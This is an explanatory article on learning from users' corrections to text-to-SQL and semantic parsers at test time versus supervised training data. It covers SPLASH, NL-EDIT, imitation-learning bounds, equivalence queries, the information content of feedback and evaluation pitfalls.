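# Learning from users' corrections at test time, compared with supervised training data

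## What is a correction at test time, and how does it differ from training data?

A parser is a program that turns a sentence into a formal structure. In the older sense of the word, still used in *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021), the structure is grammatical and shows how the words of the sentence fit together. A semantic parser represents the sentence's meaning as an expression that a computer can execute. *Bootstrapping Semantic Parsers from Conversations* (Artzi and Zettlemoyer, 2011) gives a flight-booking example in which "I want to go to Seattle on Friday" becomes the formula to(x, SEA) ∧ date(x, FRI), which picks out every flight x that goes to Seattle on a Friday.

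Text-to-SQL is semantic parsing for databases. SQL is the standard language for querying databases made of tables. A text-to-SQL parser receives a question and the schema, which lists the tables and columns, and has to produce a query whose result answers the question. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) starts with a very simple question, "How many orders were placed in 2023?" The parser has to turn "how many" into a count and "in 2023" into a filter on the right column. This is easy with five columns to choose from, but company databases often have more than a thousand.

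The usual way to build such a parser is to train it before anyone uses it. Annotators write questions and, for each one, the query they take to be correct, known as the gold parse. This gives a fixed list of pairs

$$\{(u_1, y_1), (u_2, y_2), \dots, (u_N, y_N)\}$$

where u is a question and y its gold parse. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model tends to produce y when it receives u. This is training-time supervision. Spider, a widely used dataset, has 10,181 questions over 200 databases; BIRD, a later and harder one, has 12,751 pairs over 95. Such data is expensive because, as Labutov, Yang and Mitchell point out in *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (2018), only people who know the formal language can write the gold parses. After training come testing and release, and in the traditional pipeline nothing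 that users do from then on changes the parser.

A "gold" query is one that an annotator marked as correct, but it can still be wrong. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts audit two popular benchmarks with the help of an AI reviewer. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a 500-question subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public gold queries. For example, one question asked about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but its gold query also counted kindergarten. These figures include ambiguous questions, so the share of plainly wrong queries is lower. Errors are therefore a concern with annotators' labels as well as with users' corrections.

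### A question about "film"

Test time, or deployment, is when a released system answers real inputs. A correction is feedback from that period that identifies what is wrong with an output or what the output should have been. Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, built SPLASH, a dataset of such corrections, by showing a parser's mistakes to crowd workers who acted as users.

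One of their examples concerns a theme-park database. Its table of locations has four columns: an ID, a name, an address and other details. The request is to find all the locations whose names contain the word "film", and the parser produced this query:

```sql
SELECT Address FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'
```

The filter is fine. `LIKE '%film%'` keeps every row with "film" somewhere in the name. But the query then returns the addresses of those rows, and it does so without any error message. The worker, who knew no SQL and saw only a plain-English explanation of the query, wrote: "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". The gold parse differs in a single column:

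```sql
SELECT Location_Name FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'
```

Compare this with a training pair. A training pair holds the question and the right query. The correction comes with the question, the schema, the wrong query and a short remark, and the right query is exactly what is missing; somebody or something has to work it out. The remark is also useless by itself, since "Address is wrong" means nothing to a reader who has not seen the query it refers to. (SPLASH does contain the gold parse, but only because the questions came from Spider. In real use, Elgohary and colleagues note, the nearest equivalent is whatever query the user finally approves after a round or more of corrections.)

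However, the correction adds information that the question lacked. The user asked for locations without specifying which column to return, so an address was a reasonable answer. The user knew what they wanted, but told the system only because its answer was wrong.

### Repair, storage and retraining

Suppose another user asks the next day for all the locations whose names contain "water". The system's response depends on what it did with the first correction.

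If the system only rewrote the query and returned the names, the parser is unchanged and may well return addresses again. If it saved the correction in a memory store, a searchable record outside the model, it can look up the film case and give it to the model along with the new question. *MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reuses past SQL corrections in this way without changing the model's weights. The remaining option is to change the weights, so that the model returns names by default without a lookup, perhaps even for questions where the user did want an address.

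Storage and weight updates count as learning because they change the answers to later questions. Repair does not, since it leaves those answers unchanged. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that without a persistent update, the improvement stays confined to the current dialogue. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes the tradeoffs between the two ways of making it persist. Stored experience needs no training and is available for the very next task, but it takes up some of the model's limited input space and must be processed with every query. Weights take up no input space, but updating them requires a lot of computation, and a change that helps one task can make the model worse at another.

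Some methods change the weights for a single hard input and then reset them, so the change is a repair, though an unusual one. For this reason, recent surveys of language-model agents classify changes by timing. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses "intra-test-time" for adaptation tied to the task at hand, and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "inter-test-time" for changes that carry over to later tasks.

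The literature often blurs the distinction between repairing an output and learning from the correction. *NL-EDIT* (2021), which presents a system that turns a worded correction into edits of the query, reports a gain of up to 20% in the accuracy of existing parsers after one turn of correction. The gain comes from the parser, editing model and user together; the parser alone is no better at the next question. Elgohary and colleagues are more careful and state that they do not try to improve the parser in general. Even the surveys confuse the two. In 2016 Luheng He and colleagues built a system that asked non-experts simple questions about uncertain grammatical parses. Elgohary and colleagues say it used the answers to regenerate the parse, which would be repair, while Wang and colleagues say it used them in retraining the parser, which would be learning.

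Test-time corrections and training data are also easy to confuse because the component that applies a correction usually needs training of its own. The correction models in SPLASH learned from 7,481 examples with gold parses, all collected before any hypothetical release. A system can therefore be very good at using corrections at test time solely because of its supervised training.

### From a shrug to a full query

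Users can respond to a bad answer in many ways, which differ in how much they reveal and how much work they take. The table shows six of them for the film query, from least to most informative.

| Form of feedback | With the film query | What it asks of the user | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reaction | The user retypes the question in other words | Nothing extra | Whether anything was wrong at all |
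| Verdict | The user clicks "wrong" | Judging the answer, then one click | Which part is wrong |
| Marked error | The user highlights "Address" | Finding the fault in the query or a picture of it | What belongs there instead |
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | The user picks "name" from a list of columns | Reading the options | Any error the question did not cover |
| Correction in words | The user writes that the name was wanted | Finding the fault and describing it | How the words map onto the query |
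| Full demonstration | The user writes the right SQL | Knowing SQL and the schema | Nothing, if the user is right |

*Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) defines implicit feedback as what a system infers from people's behaviour while they do their own tasks, whether or not they know their behaviour is being treated as a judgment. This feedback takes no extra effort from users, but it is ambiguous. A user who rephrases a question may be unhappy with the answer or may have thought of a better question.

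A verdict is clearer but carries little information, and "wrong" carries less than "right". A "right" turns the question and the displayed query into a labelled pair, as good as an annotator's if the user judged well, whereas a "wrong" rules out only that query. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns only what the slot machine he played pays. The text-to-SQL system that Iyer and colleagues built in 2017 dealt with the imbalance by adding the queries that users approved to its training set and sending the rejected ones to crowd workers, who supplied the correct queries.

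Multiple-choice questions shift work from the user to the system, which has to guess where the error is. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) lists three systems of this type, DialSQL, MISP and PIIA, and argues that fixed options cannot cover the variety of SQL errors. In its own system, the user edits a plain-English explanation of the query, a form of feedback somewhere between marking an error and giving a correction in words.

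Corrections in words take more effort. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) rate corrections high on expressiveness but low on ease, since the person has to imagine a better output and then describe it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, cites a finding that written feedback takes about three times as long as choosing between two outputs. The SPLASH workers needed an average of six minutes per example, which is a long time for someone who only wants a list of locations. Someone asking about a familiar database should be quicker, though, because the workers first had to read an unfamiliar schema and an explanation of the query.

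The table's order is approximate, since a well-chosen multiple-choice question can provide more information than a vague sentence. The table also omits the correct answer itself, a form of feedback that researchers have used heavily. An annotator who knows that the answer is 14 can supply that number without writing any SQL. Labutov and colleagues point out that this does not work in deployment, because people ask a database questions precisely because they do not know the answer. At the bottom of the table, a correction is also training data, since a user who writes out the right query has produced a labelled example.

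Early research used signals that carry little information. *Driving Semantic Parsing from World's Response* (Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2010) trained a semantic parser on right-or-wrong signals alone and found it competitive with fully supervised parsers. In 2011 Artzi and Zettlemoyer learned from logs of a travel-planning system, using the clarifications that followed a misunderstanding to recover what the user had meant. Over the following decade researchers tried most of the types of feedback in the table. Li and Jagadish let users edit a parse on screen in 2014. In 2018 Gur and colleagues asked users multiple-choice questions, and Lawrence and Riezler trained on logs of marked errors. In 2019 Yao and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions while the query was being built. SPLASH and *NL-EDIT* brought free-form corrections to text-to-SQL in 2020 and 2021. Large language models then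 made it much easier to act on a correction written in ordinary language within a conversation, and researchers turned to what the system retains afterwards. By 2026 Li and colleagues were sorting each piece of a user's message by how widely it should apply, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examined when feedback during use makes a small model better and when it makes it worse. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran agents through streams of related tasks, updating memory, weights or both along the way. Their agents learned from test results and other signals from the environment rather than from users, so the findings are more relevant to how to keep a lesson than to how to get one from a person.

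### Measuring whether a correction helped

The main yardstick in text-to-SQL is execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the gold parse:

$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(\hat{Q}_i, D_i) = f(Q_i, D_i)\right]$$

Here f(Q, D) is the result of running query Q on database D, Q̂ is the parser's query, Q is the gold parse, and the bracket equals 1 when the two results agree and 0 otherwise. Comparing results is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, because SQL allows many ways of writing the same query. But a wrong query can sometimes return the right result. If no location in the theme park had "film" in its name, the address query and the name query would both return an empty list, and the wrong one would count as right. The best published result on BIRD's test set is 81.67% by this measure, according to Dave and colleagues,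 though the audit of BIRD's gold parses makes it hard to know what accounts for the remaining 18 points.

Correction accuracy is the share of initially wrong parses that become right after feedback. SPLASH counts a parse as right only if the structure of the query matches the gold parse, which is a stricter test than comparing results. Under either test, correction accuracy leaves out regressions, which are outputs that were right before a change and wrong after it. For example, if a parser answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and an update fixes 12 of the 30 failures, correction accuracy is 40%. If the same update breaks 7 of the 70 correct answers, overall accuracy rises only from 70% to 75%.

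Many of these experiments replace the person giving feedback with a simulated user, a program that often has access to the gold parse (the correct query), which no real user has. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, so agents succeeded more often with them than with humans. The simulators also rated the service more favourably. The tasks were airline and retail requests, not database questions, but a simulator that knows the correct query seems, if anything, more likely to make a parser look better than it is.

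The other stand-in is the LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. It is useful after release because live users' questions have no gold parse, which is needed to compute execution accuracy. In *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, Arif and Singh (2026) propose a judge that sees the question, a reworded version of it and the generated query. They acknowledge that such judges can give different verdicts on the same case from one call to the next. Even a consistent judge could reasonably pass the film query, because it would see a request to find locations and a query that returns their addresses.

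## Why learn from users after release instead of labelling more data first?

A team with a mediocre parser can pay annotators for more gold parses before release, or release the parser early and learn from its users. Supporters of early release argue that users ask questions annotators did not foresee, that users know what they meant, that their feedback costs less than expert labels, that private data can be kept from annotators, and that corrections target the parser's mistakes. These reasons are independent, and some have much better evidence than others.

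### Questions that annotators did not foresee

Annotators have to guess what users will ask. In one cheap method of collecting data, for example, a program generates queries along with a stilted English version of each, and crowd workers rewrite the English so that it sounds natural. The data can therefore contain only questions that the program can generate. *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback* (Iyer, Konstas and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which this method could not have produced 48% of the questions that users asked about a calendar.

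The mismatch lowers accuracy considerably. In *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, Herzig and Berant (2019) found that models trained on rewritten questions averaged 51.3% accuracy on real questions across two datasets. When they instead started from real, unlabelled questions and used crowd workers and a paraphrase model to find the right query for each one, average accuracy rose to 70.6%.

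This is good evidence for collecting users' questions but weak evidence about learning from corrections, because nobody in the experiment corrected a parser. A company could log a month of questions, send them to annotators and get much of the same benefit. But it would have to do this again whenever users' needs changed. Labutov and colleagues point out that even cheaper kinds of label require a dedicated round of annotation, whereas corrections arrive during normal use.

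### Intentions, costs and privacy

An annotator who reads a log sees only the words of the question. In the film example, the annotator would have had to guess which column the user wanted. Users may also know things about their database that no document records.

Users who do not know the answer to their question may be unable to tell whether the system's answer is correct. *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who asks how many students have a grade average above 3.5 and sees 103. Its parser therefore asks the user about individual parts of the query, such as which column a filter should use.

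One reason to learn from users after release is that expert labels are expensive. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, note that even gold answers are often too expensive to collect. They turn the parser's output into readable statements so that users without technical training can mark the errors. The cost argument is a little weaker for text-to-SQL than for older formal languages because many people know SQL, and Iyer and colleagues hired crowd workers who could write it.

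Giving feedback also takes users' time. Yao and colleagues count one answer from a user as one annotation, the same as one decision in an expert's gold parse, and leave realistic prices to future work. Such experiments can therefore measure how many labels are saved, but not how much money.

The privacy argument has the least evidence. Yao and colleagues argue that a parser that learns directly from its users doesn't have to expose their questions to annotators or developers, and they cite a 2019 order that made Google halt human review of voice recordings. Their own experiments use simulated users and do not test privacy. Any privacy advantage also depends on the system's design. Iyer and colleagues had crowd workers fix rejected queries, so strangers read the questions that had gone wrong. A correction stored in shared weights or shared memory can also affect what other users see.

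### How one wrong step leads to others

The argument that users correct the parser's own mistakes has a formal version in imitation learning, which studies how a program can learn to act by copying an expert.

Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The recordings mostly show the middle of the road. Once the program drifts towards the edge, it faces views that no recording contains, so it is likely to make another mistake. Let T be the number of decisions in a run and ε the probability of a wrong decision in the situations that the expert reaches. There are T chances to go wrong, and one wrong decision can spoil up to T decisions. The expected cost J of the learner π̂ therefore satisfies

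$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where π* is the expert and each decision costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that on some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes which situations the expert labels:

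1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right decision would have been in each of them.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The learner thus gets labels for the edge of the road if that is where it tends to end up. The guarantee becomes

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

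Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε_N is the error of the best available policy on the situations collected over N rounds. When an expert could quickly recover from a mistake, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When one mistake ruins the whole run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The proof also needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, an expert who labels every situation the learner reaches, and a strongly convex loss function, a condition that neural networks do not meet. ε_N may also be larger than ε, because the learner can reach harder situations than the expert does.

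Take ε = 0.01 and T = 50. The bound for copying fixed demonstrations is 0.01 × 50² = 25 mistakes. With u = 1 and the same error rate, the main term for DAgger is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 mistakes. The 25 is a ceiling, and it is a loose one at these values. Ross and colleagues also give an exact formula for one bad case:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2} \approx 9.4$$

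The formula fits a sequence of yes-or-no outputs in which each slip reverses every later output until another slip reverses them back. Even in this case, fixed demonstrations lead to about 19 times as many mistakes as the 0.5 above.

Writing a single SQL query differs from driving a car. Yao and colleagues point out that a query is right only as a whole, so the first wrong decision makes it fail and later ones cannot make it worse. They define the penalty for errors on that basis and find that ordinary supervised training incurs exactly T times its error rate, not T² times. In the example, a 50-decision query with independent errors would be entirely right about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and labels on the parser's own wrong partial queries would not change that. Their guarantee for learning from users is weaker than the one for full gold parses because it contains an extra term that grows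 with the chance that the parser is confident but wrong. In that case, the parser does not ask the user and trains on its own mistake. DAgger's advantage is more relevant to long tasks where recovery is possible, such as an agent that runs many queries in a row.

### Can fixed demonstrations avoid the penalty?

Even for long tasks, the penalty is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, kept the demonstrations fixed and asked how many of them a learner needs, instead of starting from a given error rate per decision. Their learner minimises the log loss, which means that it maximises the probability it assigns to the expert's recorded decisions. Language models normally train in the same way. With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward that the learner loses relative to the expert is at most

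$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The number of decisions does not appear. If every decision can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger.

The proof is based on whole runs. A learner and an expert who start in the same situation see the same things until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is therefore the same whichever is in control, so the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, however many mistakes follow.

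This argument requires that the expert always make the same choice in the same situation, that the model be able to represent the expert exactly, and that the model use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can do better across all problems under these conditions. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game are consistent with the theory, since longer runs did not increase the learner's shortfall. They still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that the usual assumptions don't cover.

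The condition most likely to fail is that the model can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that when the model cannot represent its target, training on one token at a time can multiply the best achievable error, measured as a distance between distributions over whole sequences, by a factor proportional to sequence length. For a simple class of models with binary outputs, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, found an efficient algorithm that reduces this factor to at most the square root of the length. For sequences of length 50, that is about 7 instead of 50, ignoring constants. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can improve on the square root in general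 if it must return a single model from the class. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the step-by-step objectives used in online imitation learning face the same length-proportional barrier, so these results are not a case for interaction.

A better reply to Foster and colleagues is that they count whole demonstrations, while a user who fixes one decision supplies only part of one. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts single labelled decisions instead. Let C be the cost of a label given on request, relative to one in a fixed demonstration, and let μ be the loss from one mistake from which the expert then recovers. The paper's guarantee for interactive labelling is better than the one for fixed data when C is much smaller than R/μ. With R = 50 and μ = 1, a label on the learner's own mistakes could cost several times as much as an ordinary label and still be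 the better choice.

Li and Zhang compared a learner that asks for labels interactively with one trained on fixed demonstrations, using four simulated robot-control tasks of 1,000 steps each. When both kinds of label cost the same, the interactive learner often needed far fewer, and on several tasks it did at least as well with half as many. The gain was small on the easier tasks. They also combined the two methods, training on fixed demonstrations first and then asking for labels. They prove that the combination is never much worse than either source alone, and they construct a problem on which it is better than both.

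### Learning only from failures

These results assume an expert who is ready to label on request. Users of a released parser are more likely to speak up when it makes a mistake. Dana Angluin described a similar form of learning, called equivalence queries, in 1988, and *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) returns to it as a model of deployed systems. The learner releases a model h from a fixed class. The process ends if h is good enough. Otherwise, the learner receives a counterexample, which is an input x where h(x) is wrong, together with the right answer c(x). It then updates the model and releases it again. The aim is to use as few releases as possible.

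Learning from users' corrections can take many releases in the worst case, even on a trivial problem. Suppose exactly one of n items is special and each model in the class marks one item. If the learner marks item 1 and the feedback is that item 1 is not special, this rules out only one model, and an unlucky learner needs n − 1 releases. If the feedback is instead a random item on which the model and the truth disagree, that item is either the one the model marked or the special one, so half the time the feedback reveals the special item.

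Braverman and colleagues generalise the random case to "symmetric" counterexamples, whose choice may depend on where the released model and the correct one disagree, but not on which of the two was released. Under this condition, the expected number of releases is proportional to the Littlestone dimension d of the class, which is the number of mistakes a worst-case sequence of inputs can force on the best possible learner. In the example with n items, d is 1 for every n.

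The proof tracks the models that are still consistent with the feedback. For any counterexample, the models that give the released model's answer and the models that give the correct one cannot both have dimension d, because the class as a whole would then have dimension d + 1. Symmetry lets the learner choose its release, partly at random, so that the dimension falls with probability at least one half. About 2d releases are therefore enough on average.

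If users report only that the answer to x was wrong, without giving the right one, the bound rises to the order of d · k · log k, where k is the number of possible answers. For a choice among ten columns, the extra factor is in the tens. For whole SQL queries, k is so large that the guarantee is useless unless something narrows down the candidates first. Braverman and colleagues show that some classes need this many releases, although others may need fewer.

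The theorems assume a finite class that contains a perfect model, counterexamples that are always correct, and a learner that knows how the counterexamples arise. They also count releases, not the computation each one requires. The symmetry condition is doubtful for text-to-SQL because a user is more likely to report an empty table than a plausible list of addresses. The chance of a report therefore depends on which of two queries the parser showed. The theorems show that feedback on failures alone can be enough to learn from, but they give little idea of how long a real parser would take to learn.

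### How much a verdict leaves out

The main theoretical objection to learning from users is that many of them will give only a verdict, and a verdict contains little information. If the parser's query is right with probability p, the average information in a verdict is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. It is 0.81 bits at p = 0.25 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9. A label identifies the whole query, so it includes the verdict and also settles which alternative is right when the parser is wrong:

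$$\text{information in a label} = H(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

H_rest is the remaining uncertainty about the right query once the user has ruled out the one shown. If there are 15 equally likely alternatives, H_rest is log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. A label then gives 3.74 bits at p = 0.25, more than four times as much as a verdict, but only 0.86 bits at p = 0.9, less than twice as much. As the parser improves, labels lose value faster than verdicts do. Language models show the same decline when they train on ordinary text. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a token can supply at most 16 bits early in training and only a few bits once training is well under way.

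Corrections in words are much more informative than verdicts. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that must find a hidden answer made of L steps, with s options for each step. The table gives the paper's measure of difficulty for four kinds of feedback on an attempt, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback | Difficulty grows with | For s = 10 and L = 5 |
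|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole attempt is right | s to the power L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | s × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the right steps | Constant | Constant |

The results assume that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the feedback does not mislead it on average, and that the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Even so, the gap between 100,000 and 5 suggests that the information objection applies mainly to clicks on "right" or "wrong". In the film example, the worker identified both the faulty column and its replacement, which is most of what a gold parse would have added.

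Reinforcement learning offers a separate argument for learning from verdicts, since it often trains language models on a single success-or-failure signal per attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, observes that this training can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. The essay's explanation is that every bit of a verdict concerns the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting ordinary text is irrelevant to it. So few bits are enough only if the model is already strong and sometimes succeeds. At best, this explains why verdicts can improve a good parser, but not why they would be better than gold parses, which are also entirely about the task and contain more information.

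### Early mistakes and later ones

Learning after release also exposes users to wrong answers, whereas mistakes during development delay the release. In the first stage of Iyer and colleagues' live test, the parser answered only 25% of users' questions correctly. Little harm was likely because the database held information about academic papers, but such low accuracy would be hard to defend for a payroll or hospital database.

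Starting with too little labelled data can also slow down learning from users. When Yao and colleagues trained their initial parser on about 500 labelled examples, all the interactive systems they tested fell far behind full supervision. Systems that started with 5% or 10% of the training data did much better. An interactive parser does not ask users about mistakes it makes with high confidence. Labelling some data before release is therefore useful even for a team that plans to learn mostly from users.

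Stronger pretrained models reduce this risk, but they also reduce the supply of corrections. Out of 100 questions, a parser with 25% accuracy makes 75 errors for users to correct, while a parser with 90% accuracy makes 10, which users have to find among 90 right answers. Corrections are therefore a poor source of bulk training data for a good parser. General labelling is not much more attractive, because each label also improves a good parser less, as the arithmetic above shows. The remaining errors probably have less to do with SQL itself and more to do with what a user meant or how a particular company uses its columns, and outside annotators are badly placed to label those.

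## How does a parser repair one answer from a user's correction?

The system produces a query and explains it in words that the user can check. The user says what is wrong, and the system produces a new query. In the film example, the system might explain that its query finds the addresses of locations with "film" in their names. The user's objection leads it to write a different query, but the parser itself stays the same.

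### Explaining a query to someone who cannot read it

A user cannot tell from the result alone whether a query is right. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (Berant, Deutch and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who asks for the last year a football team played in the USL A-League. The right query takes the latest year listed for that league. Another of the parser's candidates takes the earliest year in which the team had its best cup result. Both return 2004, so the user needs an explanation to know which one the system ran. The difference matters if the user reruns the query after the table changes.

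Elgohary and colleagues generated the explanations for SPLASH from templates. They replaced the names and values in Spider's queries with placeholders, took the 57 most common patterns, which cover 85% of the queries, and wrote a step-by-step explanation for each. For a query that finds the most common browser in a table, the first step counts the rows for each browser ID, and the second finds the ID and name with the largest count. The wording is stiff, but it follows the query exactly. A language model would write more fluently, but it might describe what the user asked for instead of what the query does.

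Berant and colleagues explained each query in words and also highlighted the table cells it returns, the cells it examines on the way and the columns it uses. They compared two groups of ten crowd workers, who each judged candidate queries for 20 questions. The group that saw both kinds of explanation took 16.2 minutes on average, while the group that saw only words took 24.7 minutes and was equally accurate. Workers who saw only the formal queries could not pick out the right ones.

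The SPLASH workers were also good at judging explained queries. Elgohary and colleagues mixed 427 correct queries into the set, and the workers accepted 96.4% of them. The workers also accepted 279 queries that did not match the gold parse, and on inspection 95.5% of these were correct. However, nearly nine in ten of the queries they saw were wrong, and their job was to look for mistakes. Someone who uses a good parser and expects correct answers will probably check less carefully.

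### The SPLASH experiment

To collect realistic mistakes, Elgohary and colleagues trained a parser called Seq2Struct on 80% of Spider's training questions, ran it on the other 20% and kept the queries it got wrong. They did this three times with different splits. They also added some of the parser's second-ranked queries whose probability was almost as high as that of the top-ranked query. Ten crowd workers then wrote the feedback, with a limit of about 15 words so that they would describe the change and not the whole query. Other workers paraphrased this feedback, which brought the total to 9,314 pairs of questions and feedback.

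Most of the mistakes were small. More than 78% of the wrong queries were within three edits of the gold parse, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a run of adjacent words. About two thirds of the edits changed a single word, and 89% of those changed a table or column name, as in the film query.

The feedback varied more in quality. The researchers read 200 remarks and judged that 81.5% fully described the fix, 13.5% described part of it and 5% only reworded the question. One question was about races held between 2009 and 2011, and the parser had searched for racing circuits with a latitude between 2009 and 2011. The worker wrote that the parser should use the races table, which is true but leaves the parser to work out most of the query.

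The paper reports the 81.5% as its estimate of human accuracy on the correction task, but nobody measured how well people correct queries from these remarks. A person could misread a complete remark or work out the whole fix from a partial one.

The table compares several methods on the test set. End-to-end accuracy is measured on all the questions in Spider's development set, including those the parser answered correctly at the first attempt.

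| Method | Correction accuracy | End-to-end accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 41.30% |
| Take the parser's second choice and ignore the feedback | 11.85% | 47.15% |
| Seq2Struct, given the question and the feedback | 13.72% | 48.08% |
| Hand-written rule that matches the feedback to the parser's other candidates | 16.63% | 49.51% |
| EditSQL, given the question, the wrong query and the feedback | 25.16% | 53.73% |

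EditSQL is a parser designed for conversations, where each new query is often a modified version of the last one. It treated the wrong query as its previous answer and the feedback as the user's next message. Seq2Struct, which was not given the wrong query, did worse than a simple rule that used it. This is plausible because remarks like "Address is wrong" refer to the query. Labutov and colleagues had earlier found that including the wrong parse did not help, but their parser handled only two narrow domains, email and biographical research.

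The end-to-end figures come from a formula:

$$\text{end-to-end accuracy} = \frac{427 + 511X}{1034}$$

The parser answered 427 of the 1,034 questions in the development set correctly. For another 511, it produced a wrong query that the templates could explain. With a correction accuracy of 25.16%, the model fixes about 128.6 of these queries, which brings the total to 555.6 correct answers, or 53.73%.

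The remaining 96 questions stay wrong whatever the user does, because their queries cannot be explained with the templates, so even perfect correction would give only 90.7% accuracy. The formula also assumes that users leave the 427 right answers alone. The workers rejected 3.6% of the correct queries they saw. If users did the same and every rejected answer became wrong, accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points.

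The second row of the table is a baseline that takes the parser's second choice. This requires knowing only that the first choice was wrong, which a user can indicate by clicking "wrong". It fixes 11.85% of the errors, nearly half as many as the best model fixes with a written explanation of the mistake.

The best model did depend on the content of the feedback, though. When Elgohary and colleagues shuffled the feedback so that each query was paired with feedback on another query, correction accuracy fell to 5.6%. The model had also adapted to the mistakes of one parser. It fixed only 14.6% of 179 errors that EditSQL made when parsing questions directly.

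### Turning a remark into edits

If most wrong queries are a few edits away from the right one, and users mostly describe those edits, the correction model can output the edits instead of a new query. *NL-EDIT* does this. It divides a query into clauses, such as SELECT for the columns to return and WHERE for the filter, and represents the difference between two queries as a list of items to add to or remove from each clause. A neural network generates this list from the feedback, the explanation, the question and the schema. An ordinary program then applies the edits to the query.

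For the film query, the right output is two edits:

```
SELECT: remove Address
SELECT: add Location_Name
```

The program does not change the filter, so the model cannot break it by accident when it fixes the column. A model that rewrites the whole query must also reproduce the filter correctly.

The difficult part is working out which edits the user means. One user wrote "find last name" about a query that returned first names. Alone, this could mean that the last name should replace the first name or appear beside it. The question had asked for full names, so the right edit was to add the last name and keep the first. The explanation matters even more than the question, because users borrow its wording and refer to its steps by number. Removing the explanation from the input lowered correction accuracy from 41.17% to 26.80%, while removing the question lowered it only to 38.27%.

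Without any feedback, the model still fixed 19.81% of the queries. Seq2Struct made some kinds of mistake so regularly that a model could learn to undo them from the question and the explanation. As with SPLASH, only about half of the successful repairs depend on the words of the correction, and for the rest the user only has to indicate that the query is wrong.

Treating corrections as edits also let the researchers generate training data. They wrote 26 small programs that each introduce a particular kind of error into a correct query and produce matching feedback. For example, one program might swap a column and produce feedback that asks for the original column back. Training the model on 50,000 of these artificial examples before training it on human feedback added about six points to its correction accuracy.

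Correction accuracy does not count partial repairs. In 72% of the test cases, the new query had fewer errors than the old one, though it was not always fully correct. A second remark from the user might have fixed the remaining errors. In 17% of cases, the new query had more errors.

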